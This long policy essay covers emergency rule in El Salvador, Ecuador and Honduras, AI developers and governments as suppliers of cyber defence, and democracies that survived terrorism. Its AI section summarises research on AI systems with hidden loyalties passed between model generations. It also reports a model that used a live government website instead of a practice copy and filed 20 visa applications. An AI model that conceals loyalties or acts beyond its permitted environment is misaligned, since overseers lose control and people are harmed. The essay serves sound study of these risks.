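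Many Salvadorans apparently think they still have a democracy. El Salvador Now's *Latinobarometer* (2023) describes a survey in which people were satisfied with their democracy although 61% were afraid to voice their opinions. They may understand democracy as a government that does what most people want. In June 2025, Bukele told the country that he did not care if people called him a dictator and that he preferred that to Salvadorans dying in the streets.

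The trust is also personal. In January 2026, Iudop (2026) found that people most trusted the president, the government and the security forces, while political parties and the Assembly, which renews the emergency every month, were among the institutions they trusted least.

### Copies in Ecuador and Honduras

Ecuador's homicide rate rose more than fivefold to 46 per 100,000 people in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Homicide rates in Ecuador have increased steeply in the last few years*. In January 2024 President Daniel Noboa declared an emergency, and soldiers began detaining suspects and took over the prisons. About a month later the government reported that daily homicides had dropped from 28 to six, and an article on the site Ecumenico presented this as a sign that Bukele's methods could work elsewhere. But 2025 was the most violent year in Ecuador's history, according to LatinNews'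 *ECUADOR* (2026).

Honduras declared its emergency at the end of 2022 under President Xiomara Castro and extended it from 162 neighbourhoods to 226 of the country's 298 municipalities. In 2024 it had 26 homicides per 100,000 people, its lowest rate in 30 years. But ACLED's *Violence has gone down during Xiomara Castro’s term* (2025) concludes that the gangs kept their territory. They seem to have avoided attention by making victims disappear instead of leaving bodies, and recorded disappearances rose from 1,230 in 2023 to 1,523 in 2024. MS-13 had also absorbed or driven out rivals, which left fewer gangs to fight one another. Seven in ten Hondurans believed homicides were rising.

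Castro's party lost the presidential election of November 2025, and the new president, Nasry Asfura, dropped the emergency when he took office. Violence did not jump. Proceso Digital's *Seguridad reporta avances significativos en prevención de violencia en primer semestre* (2026) gives an official rate of 11.74 for 2026. That figure may cover only half a year, but even doubled, to about 23, it would be lower than the 2024 rate. Quintero's *Gobierno de Nasry Asfura analiza retomar el estado de excepción* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Asfura considered bringing the emergency back in the worst areas. Within a week, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *Honduras cambia estrategia de seguridad y declara terroristas a tres estructuras criminales* (2026), his government had decided against it for now and chosen specialised judges and a maximum-security prison system instead.

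These disappointments are more typical than El Salvador's success. American Affairs argues that military crackdowns on crime in Latin America since the Cold War have almost always led to more violence, as in Mexico after 2006. One likely reason is how gangs earn money. Salvadoran gangs lived mainly on extortion, so their members had to stay in the neighbourhoods they extorted, where residents and police knew many of them. The police already had files on 58,270 gang members and collaborators. Ecuador's gangs profit from cocaine passing through the country's ports, and the money pays for better weapons and recruits to replace imprisoned members. In Honduras, MS-13 had given drugs priority over extortion, and other armed groups operated in remote areas.

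El Salvador is also small and densely populated, and its state had enough soldiers, police and prison space to act everywhere at once. Honduran security forces claimed just over 5,000 arrests for extortion and other serious crimes, or about one for every 2,000 people, compared with one for every 70 in El Salvador. Honduras therefore never fully tried Bukele's method. In Ecuador, the Constitutional Court, which Noboa did not control, struck down several of his emergency decrees. Bukele's defenders could cite those rulings as proof that independent judges get in the way of safety.

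Jamaica is a counterexample. CaribMagPlus reports that its homicide rate fell from 40.1 to 23.7 per 100,000 people in 2025, when the government combined states of emergency with a lasting military presence and social programmes in particular communities. The opposition can vote down the extension of an emergency and has done so, most recently in 2021. Jamaica's homicide rate is still far higher than El Salvador's official rate, but it fell sharply in a single year without the government dismissing judges.

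People who use AI to commit fraud or hack banks resemble cocaine traffickers more than extortion gangs, since they don't need to control a neighbourhood and the police have no list of them. Arresting one person in 70 would probably not stop them. A leader who promised to treat hackers as Bukele treated the gangs could take the same powers, but would struggle to produce the visible results that made Bukele popular.

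### Whether people could change their minds

El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, says the emergency will end "when the people want", according to Europa Press' *El vicepresidente de El Salvador* (2026). Salvadorans don't vote on the emergency itself, so to end it they would have to elect different leaders.

Some grievances might one day lead them to do so. In the December 2026 poll, 57.7% described the cost of living as bad or very bad. Economics Observatory's *The development challenge in El Salvador* notes that researchers had long seen crime as a major obstacle to growth, yet the evidence of an economic boom since crime collapsed is mixed. Safety may also win fewer votes once people take it for granted, especially among those too young to remember the gangs. In a May 2026 poll, Iudop (2026) found a marked preference for Nuevas Ideas but also some interest in new parties.

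Turning discontent into a change of government would be difficult. Each opposition candidate was unknown to at least 60% of people. At least 53 journalists have gone into exile, according to Capacity4dev's *El Salvador Enabling Environment Snapshot*. In May 2025 police arrested Ruth López, a well-known anti-corruption lawyer, and the human rights group she worked for left the country two months later. Secret statistics could hide a rise in murders for a while, but shopkeepers would soon notice if extortion resumed.

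Abolishing the second round of voting also helps Bukele. If his support fell to 40% and two opponents won 35% and 25%, he would now win outright. The old rules would have required a run-off against the stronger opponent, which he might well have lost.

Voters elsewhere have been able to reject a government or its plans. Ecuadorians re-elected Noboa in April 2025, but that November they rejected all four of his referendum proposals, including one for an assembly to write a new constitution. Hondurans voted out the party that had imposed their state of emergency. In both countries the leader had failed to make people feel safe, and the opposition could still organise and win. Bukele has not yet failed in that way, so nobody knows whether he would accept defeat. Fujimori, whose self-coup was similarly popular, lost power through a scandal, not an election. If Bukele wins in February 2027, Salvadorans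 will not be able to vote him out until 2033.

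## Frontier AI developers and governments as suppliers of security

Nayib Bukele could send soldiers into gang-controlled neighbourhoods, but they are little use against hackers in another country. The only effective defence against attacks made with AI might be stronger AI. Whoever controlled that AI, whether a government or a frontier AI developer, would become a protector that would be hard to do without.

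### How protection turns into control

Such a protector would probably gain power gradually. A bank might first let it scan software for flaws and later watch the whole network for intruders. The protector would see the attacks on all its clients, so it would learn faster than rivals with fewer clients. The bank's own security staff would leave or fall out of practice. When the contract came up for renewal, the protector could ask for more money, more data or political support.

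How much it could ask for depends on the bank's alternatives:

most the bank would concede = expected loss with the next-best protection − expected loss with the best

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks would cost the bank 10 a year under the best protector:

| Next-best protection | Expected loss with it | Most the bank would concede |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 |
| A weak rival | 60 | 50 |
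| A close rival | 15 | 5 |

In this example, a protector gains much more power from a lack of competition than from disorder. If attacks became more common and every loss doubled, a protector with a close rival could extract 10 instead of 5. If attacks stayed the same but the rival disappeared, the protector could extract 90.

Protection is most likely to become control when four conditions hold together:

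- Only the protector has AI that can stop the attacks.
- The protector has deep access to its clients' systems, so it could also spy on them or shut them down.
- Clients have no substitute, such as older defences, paper records or the option of disconnecting.
- No outsider can audit what the protector does.

Nozick expected the market for protection to tend towards monopoly because protectors might have to fight each other on behalf of their clients. That pressure is weaker in cybersecurity, because companies that defend banks against hackers do not fight each other. A bank whose protector stops 95% of attacks loses little if a rival bank's protector stops 97%, unless attackers respond by switching to the less protected bank.

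### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known argument that the world may need a very powerful protector. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because building them takes scarce material and a large industry. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from glass, metal and a battery.

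His hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no world authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

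Suppose one person in ten million would destroy a city if it were easy. In a world of eight billion people, that is 800 attackers. If police stopped 99% of them, the other eight would still each destroy a city. Most police forces stop a far smaller share, since they mainly catch people after a crime.

Bostrom considers halting dangerous research and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would be enough. That leaves preventive policing good enough to stop almost every attacker, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. He illustrates preventive policing with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would record continuously, and officers would check any behaviour that computers flagged as suspicious.

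He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that such surveillance could entrench a despot. One safeguard he suggests is building the system to work only when several independent parties give permission.

Bostrom's hypothesis concerns devastation at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The break-ins and outages of 2026 did far less harm than that. An engineered pandemic might do that much, and defenders cannot repair human bodies as quickly as software, so his argument applies better to biology than to hacking.

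Bostrom's argument also gives little support to a national strongman. A ruler who policed one country perfectly could not stop someone in another country from releasing a virus. His remedy would need to cover the whole world, which would increase the risk of lock-in.

### AI-enabled coups

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger of relying on a powerful protector. They argue that AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

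Advanced AI could help a strongman take power in three ways. First, AI systems that obey one leader could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse an unlawful order. Second, AI systems might have secret loyalties. A chief executive could tell each generation of AI to hide such a loyalty in the next, until these systems were running military equipment. Third, a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

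Exclusive access to AI matters most for a supplier of security, because executives or officials could demand it "on security or productivity grounds". They might then use the AI to hack the army's autonomous weapons. Controlling a small part of the army could be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. A million copies of an AI system working around the clock would also give them about as many working hours as five million full-time employees.

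This argument relies on imagined scenarios and on AI much more capable than anything available when Forethought published it in April 2025. The evidence for secret loyalties consists of demonstrations in which researchers built models that hid their goals until they could act on them. But such a coup might come with little warning, so waiting for clearer evidence is risky.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share their best capabilities with several independent groups and let outsiders check models for secret loyalties. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one company and avoid a single centralised AI project "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks". Bostrom's black ball would be such a risk, so people who accept both arguments still have to judge whether defence can work without one dominant protector.

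### Sharing defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks technology can often help people defend themselves without giving anyone power over them. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up such technologies, an approach he called "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralised or democratic acceleration. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Someone who has been vaccinated or has installed a security fix does not depend on the supplier's goodwill to keep that protection the next year.

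In the earlier example, cheap shared defences would improve the bank's position even if one protector remained far ahead of its rivals. If these defences cut the bank's loss without a protector from 100 to 20, the most it would concede to the protector would fall from 90 to 10.

Buterin also argued that places that are easy to defend tend to be freer, and gave mountainous Switzerland as an example. This is weak evidence, because Afghanistan is also mountainous but is not free. A more practical problem is that many tools help both attackers and defenders. Attackers can use the same programs that defenders use to find software flaws, and they can study a published fix to learn where to look on machines whose owners have not installed it.

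Buterin accepted that defences might not be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he proposed a fallback that would let the world cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could use them to shut down a particular company or country. However, governments would have to agree to the scheme before an emergency, and chips already in use would lack the mechanism.

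### Restricted access to cyber models

Anthropic came the closest so far to being an exclusive protector when it withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026. According to Red Hot Cyber (2026), the model produced working attacks on the first attempt 72% of the time, compared with 0% for the previous Opus model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners that received access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

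OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar system. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits a known flaw. Defenders who pass OpenAI's checks can get a version that writes this code for testing on their own systems. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which will also run authorised attacks on live systems.

AI developers hold a form of power when they choose who gets the best defences. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, and that selective access lets the two companies make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from attackers. A developer in this position somewhat resembles Tilly's racketeer, who sells protection against a danger he produces, but the flaws were already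 in the software and most attackers also use other companies' tools. There is no public evidence that either company demanded political favours for access.

Anthropic's lead was also short. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber exactly a month after Project Glasswing, and The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* puts it roughly level with Mythos on tests of cyberattack skills. OpenAI says it trained this version mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable, so GPT-5.5 already had much of the ability. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Similar test scores do not prove that two models are equally useful to a bank. A leading developer can also renew its advantage with each release, but no company has yet kept a long lead over all the others.

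AI developers are gaining more access to their clients' systems. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but they cannot give the model instructions directly. This makes misuse harder because customers cannot ask for an attack. It also means that they hand over their code to a model they cannot examine or run themselves. A person must approve every repair, which limits what the model can do on its own. By October, Anthropic had set up three levels of access for security professionals.

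Some of the protection creates no lasting dependence. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let attackers crash any machine they could connect to. The repair protects everyone who installs it, including people Anthropic would never have chosen as partners, so a closely held model produced the kind of shared defence that Buterin wants. A service that monitors a network every day does create dependence, because the protection stops when the supplier withdraws.

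### Disputes between the state and AI companies

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could shut down such a supplier in an evening, when its order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm, gave no details, and that the only demonstration it had reviewed found minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving that account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

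Red Hot Cyber reports that the Project Glasswing partners also lost access, so an order made in the name of national security took a tool away from people defending critical software. Mythos 5 was available again by late August. The episode suggests that a developer could not easily become a strongman, at least while the government can enforce its orders. It also shows that depending on one protector is risky even if that protector is honest.

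A longer dispute concerns how the state may use the AI it acquires. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

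The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that could alter or withdraw its tools during a war. But a supplier needs that same influence to stop a president from using its models against citizens. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to write rules against helping with coups into their government contracts. The ruling makes it riskier for a company to insist on such terms.

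The government has been gaining early access to powerful models. The executive order that set up 30-day checks before release also encourages developers to give some operators of critical infrastructure the same early access. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed under their testing agreements with the government, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

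Testers need such versions to find out what a model can do in the wrong hands. The risk is that officials end up with capabilities nobody else has, under secret rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government agreed a voluntary framework with the main developers in August but did not publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates urged President Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

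### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals ruling, Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers to "AI"). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it too, and an independent board committee receives all the reports.

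The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. An outside auditor would provide some of the scrutiny needed, but it reports to the company's own board, and the controls cover what models might do, not what executives might do with them. A company could pass such an audit and still use its position to favour friends or spy on clients. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

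Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

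The task force has told developers to report incidents at once, and a recent case shows why. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the incident itself, but months after the first applications. The government may depend on companies' honesty for much of what it learns. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards. If he does, the companies that supply protection would help decide how closely they are watched.

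### Who the public would blame

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have privately rehearsed how they would handle a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. The argument that disorder favours the holders of powerful AI assumes instead that frightened people would turn to them. The executives think the most likely trigger for a revolt is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI replied that it rehearses many scenarios and treats none of them as inevitable.

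Curi expects people to blame Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, as well as Trump for his reluctance to regulate AI. Public proposals already include a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development. People could blame a developer even if it had little to do with the attack. The security company CrowdStrike suspects that a hacker from China used Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal South Korean bank customers' data. The hacker also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help find places to sell the data.

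A developer that was blamed for a disaster would not necessarily lose its power. In 2008 many Americans were furious with the big banks, yet Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system because it saw no safe way to let the system fail. A developer whose AI was holding off further attacks might be just as hard to punish. Developers also hope to influence the laws that Congress would turn to after a disaster, and are already trying to educate its members.

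The government might gain more than the companies. Voters who blamed developers would probably support giving officials more control over AI. If those officials then took exclusive control of the best models, anger at companies that might consolidate power would have strengthened a government that might do the same. But voters who blamed the president for failing to regulate AI might vote the government out instead. The executives' plans are evidence of what they fear rather than of how the public would behave, and no AI catastrophe has yet tested those plans.

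### Governments, single companies and many defenders

The three main ways of supplying security have different weaknesses:

| Supplier | Speed | Accountability | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Slow to build tools, but can order others to act | Courts, elections and legislators, though secrecy weakens all three | Severe if those checks fail, because it also has police and an army |
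| One company | Fast, since one update can reach every client | Contracts, regulators and shareholders, but clients cannot vote and may be unable to leave | Spying, favouritism and high prices, with greater danger if the state depends on it |
| Many competing defenders | Uneven, and slower to share warnings | Clients can switch, but nobody answers for the whole system | Small abuses are likely, but a takeover is much harder |

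A rough calculation illustrates the last column. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of abusing its position in a given year. With a single supplier, there is a 5% chance that every client suffers. With ten independent suppliers of equal size, there is about a 40% chance that at least one abuses its position, but when that happens, usually only a tenth of clients suffer. The expected number of victims is the same, but with ten suppliers, the other nine are still working and can take over the victims' protection.

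The suppliers may be less independent of one another than they look. Cisco and CrowdStrike work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic is helping security companies build Mythos 5 into their own products. Dozens of competing products could come to rely on the same two or three models. A hidden loyalty or serious flaw in one of those models, or a government order affecting it, would then affect many suppliers at once.

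Having many separate defenders also works poorly against an attack that needs one coordinated response, such as a pandemic. A government could coordinate that response and leave the daily protection of computers to competing companies. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run large cybersecurity projects. Such a body could spread warnings and fixes quickly without belonging to a single company, though whoever appointed its leaders would gain influence over those warnings and fixes.

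In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Having several suppliers protects the government against dependence on any one company, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended, but it does less to protect citizens from the government. If Anthropic will not let officials use its models for mass surveillance, they can turn to another supplier that will.

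## Democracies that survived long terrorist campaigns

In the late twentieth century, Italy, the United Kingdom, Spain and West Germany all went through years of bombings, shootings and kidnappings, and in each country voters could still remove the government afterwards. Uruguay and Argentina faced armed campaigns in the same period and became dictatorships. Comparing the two groups helps to identify which conditions, besides frightening violence, must be present for a strongman to take power. The four countries that stayed democratic still did serious harm to people's rights, and some of the laws they passed outlasted the danger.

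### Italy

*Venti anni di violenza politica in Italia*, by Schaerf, De Lutiis and colleagues, reports that Italy's Interior Ministry counted 14,591 politically motivated acts of violence from 1969 to 1987, ranging from beatings and firebombs to massacres. The violence killed 419 people and injured 1,181. In 1979 there were about seven acts a day. The deadliest year was 1980, when 125 people died, 85 of them in the bombing of Bologna's railway station.

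Neo-fascists committed 83% of the acts up to 1975. The left-wing Red Brigades then became the main threat. In March 1978 they killed five bodyguards and kidnapped Aldo Moro, a former prime minister and the president of the governing party, and in May they murdered him.

Schaerf and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that parts of the state used right-wing terrorism to counter protests by workers and students and to stop the country moving left. Courts later convicted military intelligence officers of trying to mislead the Bologna investigation, and President Giorgio Napolitano acknowledged in 2008 that people inside the state had connived with neo-fascist plotters. Any attempt to frighten Italians into accepting authoritarian rule failed. In the June 1976 election the Communists won 34% of the vote, their best result ever, and the neo-fascist party won about 6%.

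Italians accepted harsher laws. A 1975 law gave police more freedom to search people and use firearms. A decree of December 1979 let them detain people they suspected of preparing a terrorist crime, lengthened detention before trial and reduced sentences for terrorists who gave evidence. More than three-quarters of voters chose to keep these laws in referendums in 1978 and 1981. Some defendants spent years in prison before a court acquitted them. But informers helped the police break up most of the Red Brigades by the early 1980s, and Italy held elections throughout.

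In a speech published in the Presidenza della Repubblica's *Per le vittime del terrorismo nell'Italia repubblicana* (2008), Napolitano credits Italy's victory over terrorism to a state that stayed within democracy and the rule of law. In the same volume, he also credits the unity of all the parties after Moro's kidnapping. He was a leading Communist at the time, so this is a participant's judgement, and he gave it at a memorial for the victims.

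### Northern Ireland

Malcolm Sutton counted 3,489 deaths in the Northern Ireland conflict from 1969 to the end of 1998, the year of the Good Friday peace agreement. The worst year was 1972, with 480 deaths. The Irish Story's *The Northern Ireland Conflict 1968-1998* puts the population at about 1.5 million and the number of injured at up to 50,000.

In August 1971 Northern Ireland's government began interning, or holding without trial, people it suspected of belonging to paramilitary groups. By December 1975 the authorities had detained 1,981 people, according to CAIN, an online archive about the conflict. All but 107 were Catholics or republicans, although Protestant loyalists were killing people too. Soldiers beat some internees with batons.

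Internment seems to have made the violence worse. Deaths rose from 171 in 1971 to 480 in 1972, and CAIN's chronology also connects internment with growing support for the Irish Republican Army (IRA). But internment was not the only cause, since deaths had been rising before it began, and in January 1972 soldiers shot dead 13 people at a march against it.

The British Parliament kept working normally, but the British government suspended Northern Ireland's own parliament in March 1972 and ruled the province directly. A new government shared between Protestant and Catholic parties took office in January 1974 and collapsed in May, after a strike by Protestant workers that paramilitaries helped to enforce. Local self-government failed where the violence was heaviest, and a larger democracy took over. That was possible partly because more than 97% of the United Kingdom's people lived outside Northern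 Ireland.

In 1973 a single judge replaced the jury in terrorist trials in Northern Ireland, because paramilitaries might intimidate jurors. Within days of IRA bombs killing 21 people in Birmingham in 1974, Parliament passed a temporary law that let police hold suspects for up to a week. Versions of it lasted until a permanent law replaced them in 2000. Six men wrongly convicted of the bombings spent 16 years in prison.

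Trials without juries are still possible in Northern Ireland. In Hansard (2025), the record of debates in the British Parliament, a minister asks for the provisions allowing them to continue until 31 July 2027, 29 years after the peace agreement. This was their ninth two-year extension, so regular expiry dates have not ended the practice.

### Spain

ETA, which wanted an independent Basque state, killed about 850 people between 1968 and 2010. Most of these killings came after the dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975, so Spaniards had to build a democracy during ETA's deadliest years. In 1980 alone, ETA killed more than 90 people. Spain and the United Kingdom accounted for the overwhelming majority of Europe's terrorism victims in the 1970s and 1980s, according to EUISS, the European Union's security research institute.

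On 23 February 1981 Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 civil guards into the lower house of Spain's parliament and held the deputies at gunpoint. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets. Other commanders waited to hear what King Juan Carlos wanted. After one in the morning, the king appeared on television in uniform and backed the constitution. The plotters surrendered later that day.

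Terrorism helped to cause this attempt. ETA had been killing army officers, and the plotters cited the attacks as proof that civilians could not govern. They also resented the legalisation of the Communist Party and self-government for the regions. Spain's democracy survived partly because the king, whom many officers obeyed as Franco's chosen successor, refused to join the plotters, though another king might have joined them.

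In October 1982 voters gave the Socialists a large majority, and the new government brought the army under firmer civilian control. But Interior Ministry officials helped organise and fund death squads known as GAL, which killed 27 people between 1983 and 1987, mostly in south-western France. Several of the victims had no connection with ETA. The courts did restrain the state, but about 15 years late. In 1998 Spain's Supreme Court convicted a former interior minister, José Barrionuevo, of involvement in a GAL kidnapping.

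### West Germany

The Red Army Faction, a left-wing group, killed more than 30 people between 1971 and 1993. In 1977, its worst year, it killed about ten, including the federal prosecutor and Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the employers' association. Allies of the group hijacked a Lufthansa airliner that October, and German police stormed it in Somalia.

West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt managed the crisis with a committee that the constitution did not provide for and that included opposition leaders. Parliament took only days to pass a law that let the authorities cut prisoners off from one another and from their lawyers. But the government never invoked the detailed emergency provisions that West Germany had adopted in 1968, and elections took place on time.

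The job bans affected many more people than the laws on prisoners. In January 1972 the federal and state governments agreed to keep people they considered disloyal to the constitution out of public jobs, including teaching and driving trains. By the usual estimate, officials checked about 3.5 million people over the next two decades and rejected about 1,250 applicants. Most of those affected belonged to lawful left-wing organisations, and the policy began before the Red Army Faction's first major bombing campaign, so terrorism only partly explains it. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Germany had violated the rights of a teacher dismissed for being a communist.

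### Coups after the guerrillas had lost

Uruguay's Tupamaros were left-wing guerrillas who robbed banks, kidnapped diplomats and killed several dozen people. In September 1971, after more than 100 prisoners escaped through a tunnel, President Jorge Pacheco put the army in charge of fighting them. In April 1972 parliament declared a "state of internal war", and in July it let military courts try civilians. By the end of the year the army had captured most of the Tupamaros, including their main leader.

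The army was still deployed in February 1973, when it refused to accept a defence minister chosen by the new president, Juan María Bordaberry, and forced Bordaberry to give commanders a formal role in government. Parliament then refused to hand over a senator whom officers accused of helping the Tupamaros. On 27 June Bordaberry closed parliament with the army's support. Military rule lasted until 1985.

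In Argentina the violence was still going on when the army took power. Hunter (2016), in *Terrorism, Civil Liberties, and Political Rights*, gives these figures from a database that misses many killings:

| Year | Attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 15 | 5 |
| 1973 | 73 | 16 |
| 1974 | 71 | 21 |
| 1975 | 38 | 123 |

Left-wing guerrillas did some of the killing in Argentina, and right-wing death squads linked to the government did much of the rest. The army removed President Isabel Perón on 24 March 1976, promising order, and Hunter quotes an account in which the whole country "breathed a sigh of relief". He thinks terrorism played a key part in making the coup possible, although he also mentions hyperinflation and a weak economy. The relief was a mistake, as an official commission later documented nearly 9,000 people who had disappeared under the dictatorship.

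One of the two main guerrilla groups had lost its last big battle in December 1975, three months before the coup. The other was still dangerous but had no prospect of defeating the army. An election was due later in 1976.

This order of events undermines the claim that the armies had to seize power to defeat the guerrillas, since Uruguay's army had already defeated them under an elected government. But fighting the guerrillas had given that army prisoners, courts, intelligence files and a reason to supervise politicians, all of which it kept after the threat had shrunk. Argentina's army already had a habit of seizing power, with five successful coups between 1930 and 1966. Guerrilla violence gave both armies a justification for taking over, and it probably also gave Uruguay's army the means.

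Chile's army overthrew an elected government in September 1973 without a guerrilla campaign on this scale, so South American armies of the time didn't need one to take power. In Burkina Faso, by contrast, the failure to stop the violence looks much more like a cause of military rule. Soldiers took power there twice in 2022 while jihadists were still winning, and *Terrorism & Democracy in Burkina-Faso* (Zagre, 2025) found that successful attacks had increased support for military rule.

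### How much violence there was

The table compares the worst years by deaths per million people, using approximate populations at the time. It includes El Salvador's homicide peak for scale.

| Place and year | Deaths | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1977 | about 10 | 0.2 |
| Italy, 1980 | 125 | 2.2 |
| Spain, 1980 (ETA only) | more than 90 | about 2.5 |
| Argentina, 1975 (Hunter's figure) | 123 | about 5 |
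| United Kingdom, 1972 | 480 | about 9 |
| Northern Ireland alone, 1972 | 480 | about 320 |
| El Salvador, 2015 (all homicides) | 6,656 | about 1,030 |

El Salvador's rate was more than 450 times Italy's and about three times Northern Ireland's. The comparison is rough, because homicide figures include domestic murders and killings in bar fights, and a few of the deaths in Sutton's count happened outside Northern Ireland. But these problems are too small to explain such large differences. An Italian in 1980 was very unlikely to know anyone terrorists had killed, while many Salvadorans in 2015 had lost a relative or neighbour.

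Low death rates from terrorism do not fully explain why the European democracies survived. Even if the Tupamaros had killed 100 people in a single year, which is more than most counts suggest they killed in total, the rate would have been only about 36 per million. That is far below Northern Ireland's, yet Uruguay became a dictatorship and the United Kingdom did not. Colombia adopted a more democratic constitution in 1991, when it had roughly 800 homicides per million people. El Salvador's independent courts lasted through the worst of the killing and fell only after most of it had stopped.

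### What studies of many countries have found

Hunter's study covers 48 democracies between 1971 and 2007. He tested whether their ratings for political rights and civil liberties got worse one year and five years after attacks. The ratings come from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free). He adjusted for wealth, the previous year's rating, the type of government and other differences between countries.

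Attacks generally predicted worse ratings, but the effect of a realistic increase is modest. Hunter's estimates imply that 62 extra attacks in a year (one standard deviation) raise the odds of a worse rating the next year by about 20% for political rights and 44% for civil liberties. A 10% chance of a worse rating would rise to about 12% for political rights and 14% for civil liberties.

Hunter's results appear to show that the freest democracies lose rights after attacks, although he concludes that they gain them. When attacks rise from zero to 598, the highest number in the data, the predicted chance of the best political-rights rating falls by 41 percentage points. Nearly all of that probability moves to the second-best rating, which still describes a democracy.

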